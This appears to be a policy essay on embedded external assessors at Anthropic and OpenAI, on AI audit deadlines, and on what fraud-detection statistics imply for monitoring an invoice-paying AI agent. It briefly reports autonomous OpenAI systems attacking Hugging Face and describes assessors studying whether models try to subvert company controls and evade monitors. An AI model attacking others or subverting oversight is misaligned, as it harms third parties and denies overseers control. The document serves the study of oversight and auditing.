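AI developers began to give outsiders much deeper access in the autumn of 2026, after autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An outsider who sees only the model also can't judge risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as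 the risk that its monitors don't cover every use of a model.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

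OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, is narrower. It gives four organisations separate tasks:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone could detect it.
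- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It has also agreed in principle to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

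| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the task |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A defined task for each organisation |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data | OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information |
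| Delay | Anthropic can't veto publication | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Payment | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on the company | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |

One of the main complaints about OpenAI's programme is that it gives outside examiners too little access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule might well lead an employee who knows about a hidden failure to keep quiet.

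OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the pilot a first step and says its access is not "employee-like".

The assessors also face limits on what they can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo Research from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full findings.

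Even an examiner with deep access may be unable to show the public its evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The rules let Anthropic remove any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions, with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

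METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but disagrees on an important point, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers wouldn't have learned of this disagreement from Anthropic's assessment alone, but the redactions make it hard for them to judge who is right.

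Payment creates a further conflict. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Companies also pay their own auditors under section 404, and Rice and Weber's earlier study found less reporting of weaknesses where fees for non-audit work were higher. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, which would create a similar conflict. An examiner who refuses payment from the company avoids this conflict but has to raise the money elsewhere, and may not be able to stay long enough to gain the experience that seems to help auditors.

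### Auditors by December, standards by January

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These government deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

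The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors could use that month to learn how each company works, but they can't yet know what they will have to check.

There may also be little agreement on how to measure the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, and wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop proper standards. An auditor could confirm that a company has a safety team, but that would be little evidence that its models are safe.

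An invoice agent is easier to examine, because most people agree on what a wrong payment is. A company can write the standard before it hires the examiner. The standard might require that someone phone the supplier before any payment goes to a recently changed account, that internal audit receive a copy of the log every day, and that every alarm about a large payment get a response within four hours.

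### Protect people who report early

Companies that disclosed weaknesses fared worse after a restatement, so a company should make sure that its own staff don't fare worse for reporting failures. It could promise that nobody will lose pay, a bonus or a job for reporting a failure within two working days of learning about it. Deliberately hiding a failure should be grounds for dismissal. The audit committee should see the reports and what later happened to the people who made them, because staff will judge the promise by how the company treats the first few people who report.

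The protection should cover the report but not the conduct that led to the failure. Otherwise, a careless manager could escape blame by confessing quickly. A manager who ignored alarms for a month would still have to answer for that, but her report could not count against her. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, and a company that wants to dismiss someone can usually find another reason. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of relying on companies to police themselves.

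A company also can't protect itself from shareholder lawsuits. Lawmakers could limit liability for weaknesses that a company disclosed early, but investors who lost money could fairly object. A regulator could more easily reduce its own penalties for companies that report promptly and repair the fault. It would still have to penalize silent companies clearly more heavily, and Rice and colleagues found no sign that this happened under section 404.

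### Let examiners choose from the raw records

The falsified documents at Macy's could have fooled a reviewer who read them all. An examiner who receives only a summary or a file chosen by the company is even easier to fool. For the invoice agent, the examiner should get the bank statement directly from the bank, choose payments from it, and trace each one back through the agent's log to the original invoice and email. The examiner should also phone some of the suppliers.

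The main argument against this is that each outside copy of a full log gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public AI models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both near-misses.

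The examiner can reduce the risk by working on the company's computers at its offices and taking away notes instead of records. The examiner then depends on equipment that the company controls, which is another reason to get the bank statement separately. The examiner should also list every request for access that the company refused. Transluce will do this for its pilot at OpenAI and will explain how each refusal affected its conclusions.

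Reading employees' internal messages is harder to justify. They may reveal a failure that the logs don't, as Von Arx argues, but staff who know outsiders read everything may stop discussing problems in writing. For an invoice agent, the log, the bank statement and private interviews with the payments staff are probably enough at first. The examiner could ask for messages about a particular failure if those sources conflicted.

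### Publish the monitor's misses

The regular report on the invoice agent should include the wrong payments and planted failures that the monitor missed, and every earlier "effective" verdict that later proved wrong. It should go to the audit committee and the outside auditor. A company whose agent only pays its own suppliers has little reason to tell the public, unless the failures are serious enough to affect its accounts. An AI developer has a stronger reason to publish, because other people bear much of the risk from its models and have no other way to judge its monitoring.

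Publishing a missed failure can help thieves exploit it. If a company announces that its agent accepts changed bank details from a false email address, it may get several such emails the same day. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is reasonable for an exploitable fault, but it needs a limit. The examiner might wait until the fault is fixed or 60 days have passed, whichever comes first, and then publish at least the type of failure and how long it lasted. The audit committee should be told about the failure immediately.

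A company that publishes its misses may also look worse than a rival that hides them, much as the companies in Rice and colleagues' study suffered for giving a warning. Requiring all companies to report the same categories would reduce this disadvantage. It would also tempt them to plant failures that are easy to catch, so the outside examiner should choose at least some of the tests.

Examiners should also publish any changes they make to their findings. METR (2026) published both its original review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences. A company may have good reasons to object to a draft, such as a factual mistake, and publishing an error can unfairly damage its reputation. But publishing both versions lets readers see which findings changed after the company responded, which outsiders can't see in the PCAOB's inspection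 reports.

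## Keep other ways of learning about failures

A company can report only the failures it knows about, and it often hears of them from people. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys fraud investigators every two years about frauds people committed against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, with total losses of more than $3.4 billion. Tips first revealed 43% of these frauds, and automated monitoring of transactions or data first revealed 3%.

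| What first revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Median time from start to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. External auditors were rarely the first to find a fraud, and in Donelson and colleagues' data they had reported weak controls before only about a sixth of frauds.

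When automated monitoring found a fraud, it typically took seven months, compared with 12 for the typical case. It is less clear whether those frauds were still small when it found them. One ACFE chart appears to show a median loss of $90,000 in these cases, but a table based on 50 of them shows $138,000. The median for all frauds in the study was $104,000.

### Why 3% is not the monitors' detection rate

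Most organisations with a fraud investigator use some kind of software against fraud. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 82% of respondents said their organisation used at least one type of data analytics for this purpose. Someone comparing the 82% with the 3% could easily conclude that the software doesn't work.

But the two figures come from different samples, and the 82% includes organisations that only draw charts of their data. About half (48%) used automated rules, and 43% used analytics to look for fraud in outgoing payments. ACFE sent this survey to 77,392 members and got usable replies from 713, less than 1%. Members interested in technology may have been more likely to answer.

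In the fraud study, 49% of the victim organisations had what ACFE calls proactive data monitoring and analysis when the frauds took place. If automated monitoring revealed frauds only at those organisations, it revealed about 6% of the frauds there (3% ÷ 49%), which is a better figure for comparison than 3% but still low.

It isn't a detection rate, though, because each investigator in ACFE's sample described only the largest fraud they had finished investigating between January 2024 and September 2025. A fraud that software blocked on its first day would rarely be an investigator's largest case, and many such frauds never reach an investigator.

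Suppose employees attempt 100 frauds and software blocks 60 before any money leaves. Of the other 40, tips reveal 17, audits and reviews reveal 22, and the software reveals one. A study of those 40 would find that software revealed 2.5% of them, although it caught 61 of the 100.

Monitoring can also help detect or prevent fraud without being recorded as the reason. An internal auditor might run a script, examine the most unusual payments and find a fraud, and an investigator could reasonably attribute the discovery to internal audit. A clerk who knows that software compares suppliers' bank accounts with employees' may never set up a false supplier.

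However, the study can't show whether the software deterred or blocked any fraud, because the figure could be 3% either way. It does show that software was seldom the first to find the frauds that grew large enough to be an investigator's biggest case. A company that relied on software alone might have learned of most of these frauds much later.

### Smaller losses at organisations that monitor their data

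ACFE also compared organisations with and without each of 18 controls. The median fraud cost $70,000 and lasted nine months in organisations with proactive data monitoring, compared with $150,000 and 16 months in those without it.

ACFE says that controls are "associated with" lower losses. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* says that monitoring "promotes" lower losses, but the data can't establish causation.

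Organisations with a code of conduct had a median fraud loss of $100,000, compared with $200,000 for those without one. That is almost as large a proportional gap as the one for data monitoring. Organisations that write a code probably also do many other things to prevent fraud, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than a document most employees read once. The same is probably true of organisations that monitor their data.

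Larger organisations were also more likely to have monitoring, which was in place at 58% of victims with at least 100 employees and 17% of smaller ones. Size alone can't explain much of the gap in losses, since the median loss was about the same at the smallest organisations ($126,000) as at the largest ($123,000). But small organisations were less likely to have any of the 18 controls, so it is difficult to separate the effect of one control from that of the others.

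Monitoring could lower the median loss without saving any money. If software uncovers many small frauds that nobody would otherwise have noticed, the median known fraud becomes smaller, while the large ones cost as much as before.

 Monitoring probably does shorten some frauds, but a company that installs it shouldn't budget for a 53% cut in its losses.

### What people notice that rules miss

A rule can use only what is in the company's records, and a dishonest employee often controls what goes into them. One respondent to ACFE's technology survey wrote, "Many times, fraud is related to what is not put into the system". If a supplier sends a credit note for $6,000 and a clerk throws it away, the books contain nothing for a program to flag. The company may still find out a month later, when the supplier's accounts department mentions the credit on the telephone.

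People may also know what somebody intended. Suppose a purchasing manager buys from an expensive supplier in return for a bribe. The order, delivery record and invoice all agree, and the manager had the authority to choose the supplier, so nothing in those records distinguishes the bribe from a poor decision. A rival supplier that refused to pay the same bribe knows the difference, and a colleague who overheard the manager discussing the bribe might too.

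Collusion is similar, because two dishonest employees can leave two proper approvals in the records. In ACFE's study, 49% of the frauds involved more than one person. The median loss was $55,000 for a fraud by one person and $324,000 for one by three or more. But each extra participant might confess, quarrel with the others or talk too much.

Finally, a person can report something that no one thought to write a rule for. In PwC's example of the agents that paid too much commission, a salesperson might have wondered why a barely profitable deal had earned such a large bonus. They could have reported it without knowing which agent was at fault or whether any rule had been broken.

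Tips are no substitute for automatic blocks. The typical fraud uncovered by a tip had already lasted a year. Some tips are also mistaken or malicious, and the study can't show how many because it includes only completed investigations that identified a culprit.

### Reports about the invoice agent

ACFE's percentages may not apply to AI agents. Its study would have excluded the $48,200 theft, because the thief was an outsider, and it would also have excluded an agent's honest mistakes. Mistakes may be easier to find than fraud, since nobody is trying to hide them.

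However, an agent can reduce the number of people who might notice a failure. A company that replaces eight payments clerks with an agent and one supervisor has seven fewer such people. It then relies more on reports from suppliers and the staff who order goods, each of whom will notice only some kinds of failure.

| Source | Failures it is likely to reveal | Failures it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
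| Suppliers | Missing, late or short payments | Double payments, or invoices that the supplier inflated |
| Staff who order and receive goods | Bills for goods that never arrived, or at the wrong price | A payment for real goods to the wrong account |
| Customers | Refunds that never arrived, if the agent also pays refunds | Most errors in payments to suppliers |
| Reconciliation with the bank's records | Payments missing from the books, or for a different amount | A correctly recorded payment to a thief |
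| Engineers who maintain the agent | A check that someone has switched off | A false invoice that looks normal |

The supplier in the $48,200 case would eventually have complained, but perhaps not until the invoice was several weeks overdue. The company can shorten such delays by notifying suppliers of every change to their bank details, through a contact that was on file before the change. It shouldn't rely on email, because a thief may be reading the supplier's inbox. The notice also gives some protection if a clerk skips the phone call required before payment.

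A person should read suppliers' complaints. If the agent handles them instead, it may look up the invoice, see that it paid $48,200 on the due date, and tell the supplier so. The supplier may write twice more before anybody at the company learns of the problem.

Complaints can also be part of a fraud. A thief could pretend to be an unpaid supplier and ask the company to send the money again to a new account. The person who handles the complaint should call the supplier at the phone number already on file before paying anything.

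Few suppliers will volunteer that the company has paid them twice. The company can ask its larger suppliers for monthly statements of the invoices they have issued and the payments they have received, then compare these statements with its own books. The comparison would show both double payments and missing ones.

Reconciliation is also worth keeping after automation. It first revealed 5% of the frauds in ACFE's study, slightly more than automated monitoring did. But in 7% of the cases the culprit had forced or altered a reconciliation to conceal the fraud, so neither the agent nor its owner should be able to edit the reconciliation. Reconciling daily instead of monthly would also improve the chance of recovering the money.

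### A way to report that bypasses the agent's owner

Many employees who see a problem don't use a formal reporting channel. ACFE found that whistleblowers who reported in person most often told their direct supervisor first (32%). In the payments office, that supervisor may be the manager who bought the agent and promised it would save money. Supervisors should therefore have to pass every report about the agent to internal audit within one working day, whether or not they believe it.

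Employees also need a way to report that doesn't involve their supervisor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of listed companies to let employees raise concerns about accounting confidentially and anonymously. A company can use the same channel for reports about its agents. It should offer more than one way to report, since whistleblowers who used a formal channel in ACFE's study chose web forms (46%), email (34%) and telephone hotlines (23%). About 14% of all tips were anonymous. An anonymous reporter should get a case number and a way to read and answer an investigator's questions, such as which payment they meant.

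Organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000, against $150,000 for those without one. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for data monitoring. Only 24% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones.

Training employees to recognise fraud may produce more tips, but probably not as many as ACFE suggests. ACFE says that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that revealed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations in the study trained their employees, so most whistleblowers would have been trained even if training had no effect. Allowing for that, employees at organisations with training were only about 1.2 times as likely to reveal the fraud as employees at organisations without it.

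When people report problems with an agent, the wording of the form may matter as much as their training. An employee who sees a strange payment may not think of it as fraud, and may hesitate to accuse a colleague. The form could ask, "Has an agent done something that looks wrong or that you can't explain?" Contractors and the software vendor's staff should also be able to use it. The promise not to punish people for early reports should cover a clerk who approved a payment and only later realised it was wrong.

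These reports shouldn't go into the same queue as automatic alarms, where a reviewer who has just closed 100 false alarms may give them a few seconds. Someone in internal audit should read each report the day it arrives and be able to hold payments to the supplier involved.

When a person reports a real failure, the company should find out whether the monitor had raised an alarm. If a supplier reports a wrong payment and the monitor's alarm about it has gone unopened for four days, the company needs to fix how it follows up on alarms. If there was no alarm, it needs a new check.

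### Give the agent a day off

Some companies make staff in sensitive jobs take holidays or rotate jobs, so that someone else sees their work. Only 27% of the organisations in ACFE's study did this. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 at the others, and their frauds lasted eight months instead of 12. These figures don't prove cause either, but the reasoning is sound, because a fraud that needs daily attention is hard to keep up while away from the job.

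A company could do something similar with its invoice agent. One day each quarter, clerks would process the invoices by hand without seeing the agent's decisions, then compare them with their own. They might find that the agent regularly accepts one supplier's invoices with no matching order, or that it has been paying for a service the company cancelled.

An agent that makes 20,000 payments a year makes about 80 each working day. At 20 minutes a payment, the exercise would take about 27 hours, or a day's work for four clerks. It would also show whether the company still has four people who could pay its suppliers if it had to stop the agent.
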